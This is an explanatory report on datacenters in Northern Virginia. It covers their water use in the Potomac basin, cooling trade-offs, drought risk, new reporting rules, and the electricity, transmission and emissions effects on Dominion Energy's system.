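Individual datacenters' water use is mostly secret, but utilities and regional planners have published totals that show roughly how much the cluster uses. Datacenters take about 1% of the water that the Washington region's utilities withdraw but account for 9% of the region's consumptive use, according to *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026) by the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB), which studies and plans the region's water supply. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes, and consumptive use is the part that doesn't return to the watershed, mostly because it evaporates. Utilities measure both in million gallons per day (MGD).

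Those percentages are yearly averages. Datacenters use several times as much water on the hottest days, often when the Potomac is low and residents are watering their lawns.

### Why saving water costs electricity

A datacenter's water use depends on how it releases its heat outdoors, even if a sealed loop of liquid cools the servers. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1 GW campus under construction in Indiana that recirculates its server coolant but has secured 8 million gallons per day of municipal water, which it will need for the hottest days.

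In dry cooling, fans blow outdoor air over pipes of warm liquid, and the air can't cool the liquid below its own temperature. Evaporative cooling can cool the liquid further, down to the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature air can reach through evaporation. The wet-bulb temperature is well below the air temperature unless the day is very humid.

On a July afternoon in Ashburn, the air might be 35°C and the wet-bulb temperature 25°C. Conventional servers need the building's cooling loop at about 29°C. Evaporative cooling can reach that temperature, but dry cooling can't without chillers, which use a lot of electricity. Liquid-cooled AI servers can run with a loop at around 40°C, so dry cooling can serve them even on that afternoon, but air still carries away 20% or more of the heat in an AI rack. The fans also have to run faster in hot weather, and a fan's power rises with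 roughly the cube of its speed, so running one 20% faster takes about 73% more power.

According to company disclosures collected by Han and colleagues, evaporative cooling saves 10% to 35% of electricity in peak summer conditions. These figures may be high because some of the companies want water from local utilities. The annual saving is smaller. One company's Nevada site, which mostly avoids evaporative cooling, had an annual PUE 6% to 10% higher than another of its sites that relies on it.

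Evaporative cooling can also let an operator do more computing. The grid connection limits a site's total power, and JLARC expects companies to use any electricity they save for more computing. If evaporating water cuts chiller power by 10 MW, the operator can run up to 10 MW more servers on the same connection.

Hybrid cooling systems evaporate water only in hot weather, typically for 5% to 15% of the year, so they use little water annually but a great deal on a few days. The peaking factor, which is the highest daily use divided by the average daily use, is about 2 to 2.5 for cooling towers that evaporate water all year. Han and colleagues estimate it at 6.5 for one company's hybrid campus in Iowa and at 8 or more for its campus in Leesburg, Loudoun's county seat.

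Because of these peaks, a hybrid site can need nearly as much pipe and treatment capacity as a site with cooling towers. Han and colleagues estimate that a utility would have to reserve 0.5 to 2.5 MGD for 100 MW of computing. The top of that range includes a generous safety margin.

### From the river to the air

According to ICPRB (2025), the Potomac provides about 75% of the water for the region's three main utilities: Fairfax Water in Virginia, WSSC Water in Maryland and the Washington Aqueduct, which serves the District of Columbia and Arlington. Loudoun Water, the county's public utility, long relied heavily on water bought from Fairfax Water but now also draws from the Potomac through its own intake. Its backup supply is the Goose Creek Reservoir, according to WTOP's *New report shows vulnerability of DC area water supply* (2025).

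Loudoun Water treats river water to drinking standards and pipes it to datacenters. In a cooling tower, pumps spray warm water downward while a fan pulls air up through it. A small part of the water evaporates and cools the rest, which returns to the building to collect more heat. Minerals stay behind and build up, so the operator regularly drains some of the water into the sewer and adds fresh water. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin assumes that 75% of the water a datacenter takes evaporates and 25% is drained. At that ratio, the minerals reach about four times their original concentration.

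Other customers of public water systems consume about 12% of the water they take, according to Han and colleagues, because most household water returns as sewage. This is the main reason datacenters account for a larger share of the region's consumptive use than of its withdrawals.

Some of Loudoun's sewage goes to Blue Plains, a treatment plant in Washington that discharges downstream of the region's drinking-water intakes. Loudoun Water treats the rest at its Broad Run plant in Ashburn. It releases some of that water into a stream that joins the Potomac above the other utilities' intakes, and sells some to datacenters as reclaimed water. Evaporating water that would otherwise go to Blue Plains doesn't reduce the drinking-water supply any further, but evaporating water that would otherwise pass through Broad Run can, because that water could have flowed down to the intakes and been used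 again.

### Loudoun Water's sales to datacenters

Loudoun's datacenters used 899 million gallons of drinking water in 2023, according to *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* by Privette, Cai and colleagues. The paper reports an increase of roughly 250% but doesn't give the starting year. Loudoun Water began building its reclaimed-water pipes in 2010 and now has about 20 miles of them. The pipes delivered 736 million gallons to datacenters in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn*, and more than 750 million gallons to all customers in 2025, according to Loudoun Water's *Reclaimed Water Program*.

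| Year | Type of water | Total for the year | Per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Drinking water to datacenters | 899 million gallons | 2.5 MGD | Privette and colleagues |
| 2024 | Reclaimed water to datacenters | 736 million gallons | 2.0 MGD | Broadband Breakfast |
| 2024 | Both types to datacenters, busiest day | – | 10.9 MGD | Han and colleagues |
| 2025 | Reclaimed water to all customers | more than 750 million gallons | about 2.1 MGD | Loudoun Water |

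The table's daily averages come from different years but add up to about 4.5 MGD, so the busiest day in 2024, at 10.9 MGD, was about two and a half times an average day. According to Han and colleagues, Loudoun Water's drinking-water system had a design capacity of 70 MGD and a measured peak of 41 MGD as of 2022. If all 10.9 MGD had been drinking water, datacenters' use would have equaled about 27% of that peak. Some of it was reclaimed water, so the true share was lower, but it was still far above datacenters' 1% share of regional withdrawals.

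Reclaimed water reduces the amount of drinking water Loudoun Water must treat and pipe. It also keeps some nitrogen and phosphorus out of the Potomac and the Chesapeake Bay, where they feed algae. Green Risks (2025), a blog that follows the region's water supply, quotes Loudoun Water as expecting average deliveries to reach 3 MGD within four years. Deliveries hardly grew between 2024 and 2025. The supply is limited by how much wastewater reaches the Broad Run plant and how much the pipes can carry. Loudoun Water decides which customers may connect and warns that it may limit or refuse a connection for either reason.

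Using reclaimed water also doesn't reduce evaporation. Loudoun Water counts each gallon of reclaimed water it delivers as a gallon of drinking water saved. This is correct for the treatment plant and the pipes but not for the river, because a gallon that evaporates in a cooling tower would otherwise have gone into Broad Run and then the Potomac.

### Prince William's figures

Prince William Water, which publishes less than Loudoun Water, says that the county had 34 datacenters in 2023 and that each building used an average of 13,600 gallons a day and a maximum of 102,000. That works out to about 0.5 million gallons on an average day, or about 3.5 million if every building hit its maximum on the same day. The utility puts the datacenters' share at 1.4% of its average daily demand and 6% of its maximum.

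*Water Supply Briefing* (Pannell, 2024) gives the same percentages but counts 47 active datacenters, probably because the count was newer than the water data. Pannell, the utility's chief operating officer, also listed 44 pending applications that would need 2.9 MGD. Prince William buys most of its water from Fairfax Water, which draws on the Potomac and the Occoquan Reservoir, and Pannell expected it to need more Potomac water by 2040 because of growth of all kinds.

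Prince William County has no equivalent of Loudoun's reclaimed water system for datacenters. Pannell's briefing found that one was technically possible for the Digital Gateway, a large proposed campus, but would have limited value. County guidance encourages cooling systems that use little water, so the campus would produce little wastewater to recycle, and the amount would vary a lot.

### ICPRB's estimate for the region

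ICPRB's March 2026 study is the most complete estimate of datacenters' water use in the Potomac basin. ICPRB staff calculated datacenters' average and peak water use per megawatt of power capacity in the service areas of Loudoun Water and Prince William Water, then applied those rates to places where utilities hadn't reported datacenters' use. The water data for the two main counties are measurements, but the power data are inferred from state air permits for backup generators, which JLARC had used to work out the buildings' capacity.

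The study covers more than 290 buildings with an estimated power demand of 5,400 megawatts. Individual sites use 100 to 1,600 gallons of water per megawatt on an average day, depending on their cooling systems. Sites that cool by evaporation use up to 8,500 gallons per megawatt on a peak day. About 40% of facilities use only air cooling.

ICPRB estimates that data centers in the region use an average of 800 gallons of water a day per megawatt. Multiplied by 5,400 MW, that gives 4.3 MGD, close to ICPRB's estimate of 4 MGD for average consumptive use in 2025. The 800-gallon figure therefore probably excludes water returned to the sewers, although ICPRB describes it as water use.

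Nearly all of the 4 MGD evaporates in the area that the Washington utilities serve, which includes Loudoun and Prince William. Datacenters there consume about 15 MGD on the peak day. Those upstream of the area consume less than 0.1 MGD on average and about 0.3 MGD at peak. Datacenters account for 9% of the area's consumptive use over the year and as much as 12% in summer. Across the whole Potomac basin, which includes farms, power plants and other towns, they account for 0.3% of withdrawals and 3% of consumptive use.

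The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB) projects that consumptive water use in the utilities' area will average about 22 million gallons per day (MGD) by 2050 and exceed 80 MGD on the peak day. It projects an average of 5 MGD and a peak of 17 MGD upstream. These baseline figures come from a model that multiplies forecasts of electricity demand by assumptions about cooling. PJM expects load in Dominion's area to grow 135% by 2050.

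Datacenters already use roughly a quarter of Virginia's electricity and are the main cause of the growth PJM expects, so their load would have to rise about five- or sixfold for that growth to happen. That alone would raise their water use from 4 MGD to more than 20. The water projection therefore depends mostly on the forecast of electricity demand, and it will be too high if companies build less than PJM expects.

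The cooling assumptions are also uncertain. ICPRB thinks the large new campuses may rely more on water, because evaporation is cheaper and uses less power. Han and colleagues note that liquid-cooled AI servers can run on dry cooling for more of the year. ICPRB scientist Alimatou Seck's preliminary worst-case estimate, which assumed unconstrained growth and standard cooling, was 200 MGD by 2050 (The BayNet, *As Data Centers Multiply In The Chesapeake Region, Water Use Increases Too*), two and a half times the baseline peak.

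### What Loudoun's peak day implies

Han and colleagues used Loudoun as a case study, starting from two numbers in ICPRB's longer 2025 report. On the peak day of 2024, datacenters in Loudoun Water's service area withdrew 10.9 million gallons, or 2,716 gallons per megawatt of computing load. Dividing the first number by the second gives a load of about 4,013 MW. A megawatt running all day uses 24,000 kilowatt-hours, and 2,716 gallons is about 10,280 liters, so the datacenters withdrew 0.43 liters per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating all of the heat would take at least 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, so dry cooling removed most of the cluster's heat even on the peak day.

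The 10.9 MGD was measured, but ICPRB estimated the 4,013 MW of computing load from permits for backup generators, assuming that companies install twice the generators they need and use 80% of the remaining capacity. JLARC's estimate implies only about 2,500 MW in the whole county in 2024. If that is more accurate, the datacenters withdrew about 4,400 gallons per megawatt per day, or 0.69 liters per kilowatt-hour. Elsewhere, ICPRB's report gives a lower rate of 2,435 gallons per megawatt per day, which would imply nearly 4,500 MW.

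Loudoun's 10.9 MGD is a withdrawal figure that includes reclaimed water, while ICPRB's 15 MGD is consumptive use, so the two figures don't show that Loudoun accounts for 73% of the region's peak. *Data Centers and the Delaware River Basin* (Pindar, 2026), a presentation from a neighboring river commission, gives ICPRB's estimates as both withdrawals and consumptive use.

| Estimate | Measure | Area | Year |
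|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 MGD (Han and colleagues) | Withdrawal, peak day | Loudoun Water's service area | 2024 |
| 19.8 MGD (Pindar) | Total use, peak day | Virginia datacenters in ICPRB's study | 2023 |
| 14.8 MGD (Pindar) | Consumptive use, peak day | Virginia datacenters in ICPRB's study | 2023 |
| about 15 MGD (ICPRB) | Consumptive use, peak day | Washington utilities' area | 2025 |
| about 4 MGD (ICPRB) | Consumptive use, average day | Washington utilities' area | 2025 |

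Measured the same way, Loudoun Water's datacenters account for a little over half of the peak, 10.9 out of 19.8 MGD, if the difference in years doesn't matter much. The 0.43 liters per kilowatt-hour is based on a single day's withdrawal, so it can't be compared with a company's published WUE, which is normally a yearly average of water consumed.

Han and colleagues also estimated that if every datacenter in Loudoun Water's area used evaporative cooling in summer, they would need 20 to 50 MGD at peak, compared with less than 30 MGD of spare capacity in 2022. The range is wide because they used three methods. The first extended ICPRB's own assumptions, the second applied companies' average WUE to 4,013 MW, and the third scaled up the 1.23 MGD that Leesburg has allocated to one campus. All three depend on the inferred load, so if the computing load were 2,500 MW, the water needed would be about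 40% lower.

No operator has proposed such a switch, but the calculation shows that Loudoun's modest water use depends on many sites using dry cooling. Han and colleagues think limited water capacity often forces operators to use it, while ICPRB credits the region's climate, which makes air cooling practical for much of the year. Both probably matter, but neither group interviewed operators about their reasons.

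### Low river flow and summer cooling

Hot, dry weather raises demand for water while reducing the supply. Hybrid cooling systems begin evaporating water, and people water their lawns. Trees and crops also take up more moisture, so less rain reaches the streams. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu et al., 2026) adds that the power grid is under the most strain in the same weather, which makes it harder for operators to switch to dry cooling. Heat and low flow don't coincide exactly on the Potomac, where the hottest days often come in July but the river is usually lowest in late summer and early autumn.

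Treatment plants and pipes must be large enough to meet demand on the peak day, however full the reservoirs are. In a dry season, reservoirs have to make up for low river flow over weeks or months, so total water use over the summer affects them more than use on any one day.

ICPRB's planners aim to keep at least 100 MGD flowing past Little Falls, a dam just above Washington, to protect the river below it. Two upstream reservoirs, Jennings Randolph and Little Seneca, release water when the river is too low to supply the utilities and meet that minimum. Water from Jennings Randolph, about 200 miles upstream, takes more than a week to arrive, so operators have to predict demand.

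Suppose the utilities need 500 MGD from the river on a dry day and 550 MGD is flowing toward their intakes. Leaving 100 MGD at Little Falls requires a total flow of 600 MGD, so the reservoirs must release 50 MGD. If datacenters upstream evaporate another 17 MGD, the peak that ICPRB projects for 2050, the release rises to 67 MGD. Each extra gallon used by datacenters that the utilities serve also adds a gallon to the release, unless the water comes from another source.

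ICPRB found that datacenters' water use in a summer month can be almost three times the yearly average. At an average of 4 million gallons a day, summer use could reach almost 12 million gallons a day, or about 360 million gallons in 30 days. At the average of 22 million gallons a day projected for 2050, it could reach about 2 billion gallons a month.

The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB) estimates the chance of a water shortage at 0% to 1% in 2030 and 0% to 5% in 2050. Planners worry most about a repeat of the 1930 drought, the worst on record. ICPRB expects serious shortages if a drought that severe occurs in 2050 and the region hasn't added new supplies. Climate change could reduce the river's flow in such a drought by as much as 32% or increase it by 9%, depending on how strongly flow responds to rising temperatures.

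Datacenters are one of several causes of this risk. ICPRB estimates that upstream users will consume an average of 147 MGD in summer by 2050, with datacenters accounting for only 7 MGD of that. Total demand on the region's utilities will grow from 465 MGD in 2025 to 538 MGD. Loudoun Water plans to open the Milestone Reservoir, a former quarry, in 2028, and the Army Corps of Engineers is studying further sources for the region.

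### JLARC's finding and its critics

JLARC concluded in 2024 that datacenters' current water use was sustainable, but that it was growing and could be better managed. According to JLARC figures reported by Privette and colleagues, Virginia's datacenters used about 2.1 billion gallons in 2023, just over a third of it reclaimed. The total was less than 0.5% of the state's withdrawals. A few buildings used much more than the rest, with eleven using more than 50 million gallons each and one using 243 million, or about 0.7 million gallons a day.

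Privette and colleagues argue that state totals and yearly averages hide the brief, local conditions that cause shortages. In 2024, a months-long drought in Loudoun led to mandatory limits on water use, and datacenters' demand peaked at 10.9 MGD the same year. Privette and colleagues also report that datacenters' water use rose 86% between 2019 and 2023, but this figure needs care because they attribute the increase to Northern Virginia's utilities in one place and to the whole state in another.

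Three conservation groups, including the Potomac Riverkeeper Network, object to counting the use of reclaimed water as a saving. Flores, Hart and Hunsinger write in *Safeguarding Water Supplies* that clusters of reclaimed-water systems can cut the flow returning to rivers by 60% at peak times, but they give no location or calculation. A single treatment plant's return flow could fall that much if datacenters took 80% of its water and evaporated three-quarters of what they took. A 60% cut wouldn't be possible for the Potomac as a whole, where datacenters account for 3% of consumptive use.

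Water tables in western Virginia, including Loudoun, have reportedly fallen 10 to 40 feet since 2000. Datacenter cooling is unlikely to be a direct cause, since ICPRB found that public utilities supply the basin's datacenters and that none hold permits to withdraw water themselves. But the lack of permits isn't conclusive on its own, because Virginia doesn't require them for most groundwater pumping outside its eastern region.

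JLARC and ICPRB largely agree about the present. JLARC's finding covers 2023, while ICPRB is worried about a severe drought decades from now, after a large increase in load. JLARC's finding is good evidence that datacenters aren't depleting the region's water today, but it doesn't show that they can keep growing without new reservoirs or less evaporation.

Current rules also don't cover the cluster's combined effect. States in the basin can require large users that draw directly from the river to offset their consumption when flow is low. These requirements don't apply to datacenters that buy water from utilities, and ICPRB recommends extending the requirements to them.

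### Water evaporated at power plants

These figures exclude the water that power plants evaporate to generate datacenters' electricity. Globally, power generation accounts for about two-thirds of datacenters' consumptive water use and on-site cooling for about a quarter, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Privette and colleagues. The on-site share is probably smaller in Northern Virginia because many sites there use dry cooling.

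Power plants probably evaporate several times as much water to supply Loudoun's datacenters as the 4 MGD that evaporates at datacenters across the region. A gas plant with cooling towers evaporates about 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour and a nuclear plant about 2.5, while wind and solar use almost none. If Loudoun's datacenters drew a steady 2,500 MW, they would use 60 million kilowatt-hours a day. Generating that would evaporate roughly 13 MGD if it all came from gas and 40 MGD if it all came from nuclear, the two sources Virginia mainly relies on.

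Most of the water used to generate the datacenters' electricity comes from outside Loudoun's water supply. Power plants across the PJM grid supply Loudoun, many of them outside the Potomac basin, and they generally use river or lake water instead of treated drinking water. Adding their water use to Loudoun Water's sales would therefore do little to show whether Loudoun could run short, but their use does affect rivers and lakes elsewhere. No public dataset connects datacenters' hourly load with the plants that serve them and the water those plants use.

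Dry cooling moves some water use from the datacenter to power plants, but it probably still saves water overall. If it adds 10% to a site's electricity use, power plants evaporate about 0.1 to 0.25 liters more for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Evaporating all the heat on site would use at least 1.5 liters. Even if dry cooling added 35%, the extra water at a nuclear plant would be less than 0.9 liters. Dry cooling also increases demand on the grid in hot weather.

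### What utilities must report from 2027

Senate Bill 553, which passed along with an identical House bill, takes effect in January 2027. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it adds datacenters' drinking water and reclaimed water to the reports that large water users already file with the state. Utilities must also report totals for homes, for businesses and industry, and for other uses, but only if their billing systems can already separate them.

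The law counts only datacenters with a DEQ air permit for backup generators. Nearly all large sites have one, and using the permits means utilities don't have to decide what counts as a datacenter. ICPRB's study used the same permits, so researchers will be able to compare the new water totals with estimates of generator capacity.

The reports should provide a continuous record of Loudoun's drinking and reclaimed water use, replacing scattered totals from different years. They won't show use on the day of highest demand, and ICPRB wants daily figures. The law also doesn't require utilities to report how much of the water evaporates, and it doesn't link the water power plants use to the electricity datacenters use.

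The state budget also directs DEQ to write guidelines for datacenters' water use in areas where water is scarce, although Flores and colleagues note that the term is open to interpretation. Larsen (2026) reported that a state official involved in the program expects legislators to revise the rules again in 2027.

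## Electricity demand on Dominion Energy's system

Dominion Energy, Northern Virginia's main utility, sells more than a quarter of its Virginia electricity to datacenters, its chief executive said in October 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). Their growth has used up the capacity of the transmission lines that serve eastern Loudoun and led Dominion to plan more new gas capacity than it now runs in Virginia. Datacenters currently pay roughly what it costs to serve them, but the next plants and lines will probably raise other customers' bills too.

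### How load has grown

Virginia's electricity demand barely changed between 2006 and 2020, JLARC found, because greater efficiency offset population growth. Datacenter demand was already growing quickly, but it was a small enough share of the total that savings elsewhere could offset it. Demand from Dominion's datacenter customers rose about 20% a year over the past decade, according to Utility Dive, which works out to a sixfold increase. By 2024, PJM was forecasting demand growth of 5.5% a year in the Dominion zone.

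The Dominion zone is the part of PJM's grid that covers Northern, Central and Tidewater Virginia. It includes Dominion's own customers and those of several electric cooperatives, nonprofit utilities owned by their customers. The largest cooperative is the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC), which runs one power plant, buys most of its power from others and moves it over Dominion's transmission lines.

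PJM charts NOVEC's datacenter load without giving the numbers, but it can be roughly estimated. Dominion told state regulators that datacenters used 3,583 MW in 2024 (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*), while JLARC estimated 5,050 MW for the whole state. If Dominion counted only its own customers, cooperatives supplied most of the remaining 1,500 MW or so, and much of that was probably NOVEC's. JLARC expects about 60% of future datacenter growth to occur in cooperatives' territories.

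Datacenters across the Dominion zone drew a peak of 5,563 MW in July 2025, 12% more than the 4,970 MW PJM had forecast, according to load data from utilities (PJM, 2026). The zone's all-time peak for all customers was 24,678 MW, during a cold spell in January 2025.

The Piedmont Environmental Council gives a much higher figure for Loudoun alone, saying that demand there grew from 1 GW in 2018 to 5.33 GW in 2025. UCLA's *Introducing POWERLESS* says that datacenters in Loudoun draw more than 5 GW. If PJM's measurement is right, the UCLA figure must be too high, because it would leave only a few hundred megawatts for all the other datacenters in the zone, including those in Prince William. The Council's 5.33 GW probably includes homes and other businesses, or capacity that customers have reserved but don't use.

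PJM expects datacenter load in the zone to quadruple in ten years, as the forecast in PJM's *2025 Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026) shows:

| Summer | Datacenter load in the Dominion zone |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,563 MW (actual) |
| 2026 | 7,066 MW |
| 2030 | 13,896 MW |
| 2035 | 22,426 MW |
| 2045 | 35,010 MW |

Growth from 2025 to 2035 would average about 15% a year, slower than in the past decade but from a much larger base. Datacenters are also spreading across PJM's territory, so the Dominion zone's share of PJM's datacenter load would fall from 68% to about a third.

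PJM forecasts that summer peak demand across its whole system will grow by 3.6% a year over the next decade. The equivalent forecast in 2021 was 0.3%, according to Behr (2026), in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. But the newest forecast is lower than the previous one for every year through 2032. PJM (2026) attributes this partly to a stricter rule for datacenters. It now counts near-term projects only if they have firm commitments, such as a signed service agreement or a construction contract, and it discounts later projects because they are less certain.

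The Virginia General Assembly has also questioned the forecasts. Its *HB 892*, which became law in April 2026, directs the State Corporation Commission (SCC), the state's utility regulator, to investigate them.

### Why contracted capacity overstates future load

Dominion's pipeline of datacenter projects is far larger than any of these forecasts. On October 30, 2026, the company reported 54.9 GW in various stages of contracting (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*). That is more than twice the zone's record peak. The pipeline was about 40 GW in December 2024 and 48.5 GW a year later.

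The customer for each project signs three contracts in sequence. The first authorizes Dominion to design a substation, and the second authorizes Dominion to build it. Only the third, an electric service agreement, commits the customer to take power. Customers had signed service agreements for a little over 12 GW of the 54.9 GW, or about 22%. The signed capacity grew from 8.8 GW at the end of 2024 to 9.8 GW in the autumn of 2025, according to Utility Dive.

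The total is larger when it includes requests that haven't reached a contract. According to JoJack, Dominion told the SCC in February 2026 that it had requests for about 70,000 MW, of which 45,000 MW had no connection date. About ten new requests arrive each month, typically adding 2,000 to 3,000 MW.

Customers will never use much of this capacity. A developer can reserve power for a site before it has a tenant, or ask several utilities to serve what will end up as one building. Developers that do build usually request more power than they use, partly to leave room to expand. JLARC reports that Dominion sizes its transmission for expected use, so if customers in one area request 2,000 MW but the company expects their metered load to reach only 1,000 MW, it builds for 1,000 MW.

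The pipeline is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows that demand isn't about to run out. The signed agreements alone total about twice the power datacenters drew in July 2025, and load that summer exceeded PJM's forecast. For the next several years, growth probably depends less on how many companies want power than on how quickly utilities can build power plants and power lines.

### Transmission limits in Loudoun

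A datacenter needs enough power plants somewhere on the grid and enough transmission capacity to bring their power to the site. In Loudoun, transmission capacity ran short first. Planners must keep the grid stable even if a major line fails, so they stop adding customers well before the lines are full. When studies show a new customer would break this rule, the utility must finish new lines before connecting that customer.

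In 2022, Dominion warned that constraints on its system in eastern Loudoun would force it to delay connections, and it paused new datacenter load in the county for three months. It then resumed adding load in small steps, and in 2024 it still expected the constraints to last into 2025, according to JLARC. In July 2024, Dominion told customers across its whole zone that large connections would take 12 to 36 months longer than before.

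Dominion's solution in Loudoun is a set of 500-kilovolt lines around the Ashburn cluster, where 230-kilovolt lines feed most datacenters. A higher voltage moves the same power with less current, so one 500-kilovolt line can carry as much power as several lower-voltage lines. The 500-kilovolt lines connect the Wishing Star, Mars, Golden and Aspen substations.

The Aspen to Golden segment caused the biggest dispute. It runs about nine miles from the Leesburg area toward Ashburn and Sterling, partly along Route 7 and past the Lansdowne neighborhood. Residents and the county asked Dominion to bury the line. Dominion argued that this would cost far more and take too long, and the SCC approved overhead towers in 2025. Dominion's next proposed segment, from Golden to Mars near Dulles Airport, met the same objection in Ashburn.

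Burying a line of this size is technically possible but difficult. Air insulates an overhead wire, while a buried cable needs thick insulation, a wide trench, and large stations where it enters and leaves the ground. The cable also stores electric charge, which takes up part of its capacity and requires extra equipment. Buried cables fail less often than overhead lines but take much longer to repair. If the line is built overhead, residents would have to live beside tall steel towers for decades.

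The dispute is also about who would pay to bury the lines. Customers across Dominion's system normally share the cost of major transmission lines, so they would all help pay to improve the view in Lansdowne. The Piedmont Environmental Council suggests asking whether Loudoun County would contribute. The county collects enough tax from datacenters to make that a serious option.

Loudoun's lines are a small part of a larger program. PJM's 2025 plan includes about $7.16 billion of transmission projects in Virginia. Of that, $5.4 billion is for projects that PJM considers necessary to meet reliability rules, and $1.5 billion is for projects that utilities proposed for other reasons. Another $178 million is for connecting new power plants, which the plants' owners pay for. PJM doesn't separate the spending that datacenters cause from the rest.

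These projects may also finish late. In December 2023, PJM proposed $3.5 billion of lines in Virginia, mostly for datacenters, and aimed to have them running by June 2027. JLARC said that schedule may be unrealistic because major lines often take five to seven years.

### What JLARC's model found

JLARC's consultants estimated what Virginia would have to build by 2040 under the unconstrained and half-unconstrained forecasts, compared with a case with no new datacenters. In the unconstrained forecast, the state's electricity demand doubles within ten years.

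They ran each case with and without the Virginia Clean Economy Act, a 2020 law that requires Dominion and Appalachian Power to use more renewable power and phase out carbon-emitting plants. The ranges below cover both versions.

| Change by 2040 | Unconstrained | Half of unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| New generating capacity in Virginia (36,000 MW now) | 54,100 to 56,300 MW | 31,200 to 34,700 MW |
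| Part due to new datacenters | 34,300 to 35,600 MW | 12,700 to 12,800 MW |
| New transmission capacity into the Dominion zone (8,700 MW now) | 3,500 MW | 3,100 MW |
| Additional net imports per year (38 TWh now) | 62 to 73 TWh | 24 TWh |
| Added to a monthly household bill by 2030 | $22 to $23 | $6 to $7 |
| Added to a monthly household bill by 2040 | $33 to $37 | $14 |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The new capacity is much larger than the growth in load because the capacity figures count each plant's maximum output, and a solar farm in Virginia averages only about a quarter of its maximum over a year.

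In the unconstrained case without the clean energy law, Virginia would need a new 1,500 MW gas plant almost every year for 15 years. With the law, it would need one about every year and a half. Solar companies would have to build at twice the 2024 rate, and the 8,800 MW of wind would exceed the 7,400 MW capacity of all offshore sites secured so far. The modeled buildout also includes new nuclear plants, presumably of designs not yet built in the United States.

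Even half of that demand would be difficult to meet. Without the clean energy law, meeting it would require building a large gas plant every two years, about the pace of Dominion's busiest construction period, from 2012 to 2018. With the law, the hardest parts would be adding wind power, batteries, and small "peaker" plants that run when solar and wind output is low.

E3, the consulting firm that built the model, similarly concluded that the speed of construction would very likely limit datacenter growth. In the unconstrained case, Virginia would have to add 3.6 GW of capacity a year, compared with 2.2 GW in its best single year, according to E3's *Virginia’s Data Center Boom* (2024). This makes the half case more plausible than the unconstrained case, though JLARC didn't assign probabilities.

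JLARC estimated that new solar farms would need 73,000 to 165,000 acres by 2040, on top of about 57,000 by 2025. The upper figure is about half the area of Loudoun County, though most of the farms would be elsewhere in the state, and they would serve all customers, not only datacenters.

The bill estimates are for a Dominion household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. An extra $14 a month would raise that part of the bill by about 16%, and $37 would raise it by 41%. The increases are in 2024 dollars and include only costs attributed to new datacenters in the model.

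Dominion's own projections are much higher. According to UCLA, a typical monthly bill would rise from about $160 to between $255 and $309 by 2035 under the company's 2025 plan. The $255 figure uses Dominion's method, and the $309 figure uses one that the SCC required. JLARC explains that the company's projections also include inflation, local distribution lines, and projects that datacenters didn't cause, so neither figure supports UCLA's claim that the increase would come mainly from datacenters in Loudoun.

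JLARC's estimate could be too low because it omits many lines within Dominion's zone, or too high if datacenters become more flexible. The consultants found that if datacenters covered 10% of their load with batteries or generators in emergencies, the grid would gain 2,000 to 2,400 MW of useful capacity. None of Virginia's datacenter companies took part in such a program in 2024.

### Plants, imports and emissions since 2024

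Dominion's plans have moved toward gas. Its October 2025 update included more gas and solar than the year before and slower growth in batteries (Andrews, 2025, *Dominion plans more natural gas, solar in 20-year forecast*). The plan it filed on October 15, 2026 includes nearly 9 GW of new gas plants, more than its entire gas fleet in Virginia today (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown*). That is about six 1,500 MW plants, while JLARC's half case without the clean energy law would need seven or eight across the state by 2040.

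These plans aren't binding, and the SCC must approve each plant separately. Dominion has also spent heavily on low-carbon power. Its 2.6 GW offshore wind farm, the largest in the country, was nearly complete in July 2026, according to *Dominion touts data center boom as NextEra merger faces growing scrutiny* (Storrow, 2026). Utility Dive reports that Dominion plans to spend roughly $65 billion in Virginia and South Carolina through 2030, with 45% going to transmission and distribution and 18% to new gas plants.

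Old plants are also staying open. JLARC expected utilities to delay retirements if they couldn't build fast enough, and in 2025 Virginia's plant owners retired only 80 MW. In August 2026, PJM was studying requests to connect 45.4 GW of projects in Virginia, and another 11.7 GW had agreements, but companies eventually build only a small share of the plants they propose.

Virginia uses more electricity than it produces, so it imports the rest from other parts of PJM's grid. PJM's import figures include power from plants that Virginia utilities own in other states, such as Dominion's Mount Storm coal plant in West Virginia.

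*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strain with an index that divides datacenters' projected demand in 2030 by a region's generating capacity. Virginia scores between 0.20 and 0.30, and anything above 0.25 counts as high stress. The index is a weak guide to Virginia because it covers only six technology companies and ignores imports, which are the main way the state makes up its shortfall.

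Gas supplied 57% of the electricity generated in Virginia in 2025, nuclear 28%, solar 7% and coal just under 4%. PJM reports that the state's average carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour rose that year. Total demand was also growing, but PJM gives no cause for the higher emissions rate. The mix of plants can change with fuel prices, weather and nuclear maintenance as well as with demand, so a single year's increase is weak evidence of datacenters' effect on it.

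Datacenters running at a steady load of 5,000 MW, a little below the July 2025 peak, would use about 44 TWh a year. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and coal plants about 1 tonne. With Virginia's 2025 generation mix, datacenters would be responsible for about 12 million tonnes a year, by a rough estimate.

That calculation assumes that datacenters' electricity comes from the state's average generation mix. The emissions avoided without datacenters would depend on which plants ran less. Nuclear plants and solar farms would produce about as much as before, so the reduction would come mostly from gas and coal. If only gas plants ran less, emissions would fall by about 18 million tonnes. Both estimates exclude methane leaks from wells and pipelines and emissions from the datacenters' own generators.

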